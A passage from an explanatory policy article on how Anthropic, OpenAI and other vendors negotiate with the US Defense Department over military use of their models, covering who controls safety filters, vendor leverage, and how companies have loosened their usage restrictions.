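| What happens after a breach | Anthropic may never learn of it | OpenAI can end the contract |

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might alter a model during an operation. Anthropic couldn't do that, but OpenAI says it can change what its filter blocks while soldiers are using the model. The department apparently worried less about OpenAI's ability to do this because OpenAI had accepted the department's terms. So the dispute was mainly about whether a vendor may forbid a lawful use, and only secondarily about who had technical control.

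OpenAI's position may not last, because full discretion over the filter is hard to reconcile with the clause on vendors' changes in Trump's June memorandum. OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons is also weaker than Anthropic's flat ban, since it depends largely on policy that the department writes. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March. He was criticising a direct competitor on the day it won the work, but his objection to the contract's wording was reasonable.

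A senior official told Axios in February that Google and xAI had agreed with the department to lift their ordinary guardrails. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle who hosts the models or who could later restore the guardrails. If the department or its contractor runs the filter, it can loosen the filter further without asking the vendor. If the vendor runs the filter, the department still depends on the vendor's cooperation, even if the contract forbids no uses.

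### The vendor as a second key-holder

Anthropic had something like a second key, because nobody could put a new version of Claude into service without the company. But the department could use a different model instead, and by September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified Claude work to other vendors. It would also switch vendors if the vendor of a strike-planning system held a key, unless every available vendor insisted on the same limit or the law required that limit.

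A vendor's bargaining power depends on how much better its model is than the alternatives, so it lasts only until a competitor catches up. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. The White House was also discussing how to work with Anthropic, weeks after the government had called the company a security risk.

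The government can also make refusal expensive for a vendor. Anthropic estimated that the California measures, if they took full effect, would cut its revenue from defense-related customers by 50 to 100 percent and cost it billions of dollars in 2026, though it made this estimate in a lawsuit where it had reason to stress the damage. A smaller company might not survive such a loss, and a company's directors might give in before losses became that large. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Vendors that have seen the government punish a competitor for refusing are less independent as signers.

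Vendors also loosen their own limits, and two have done so without needing anyone else's permission. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

Even if changing a limit requires the vendor and the department to agree, both may want to remove it. Anthropic had offered to drop most of its restrictions before the talks broke down over the last two, and a slightly different draft in March might have settled the dispute over those too. The ban on mass surveillance protects the American public, which took no part in the negotiations and would have learned of new wording only if one of the parties published it.
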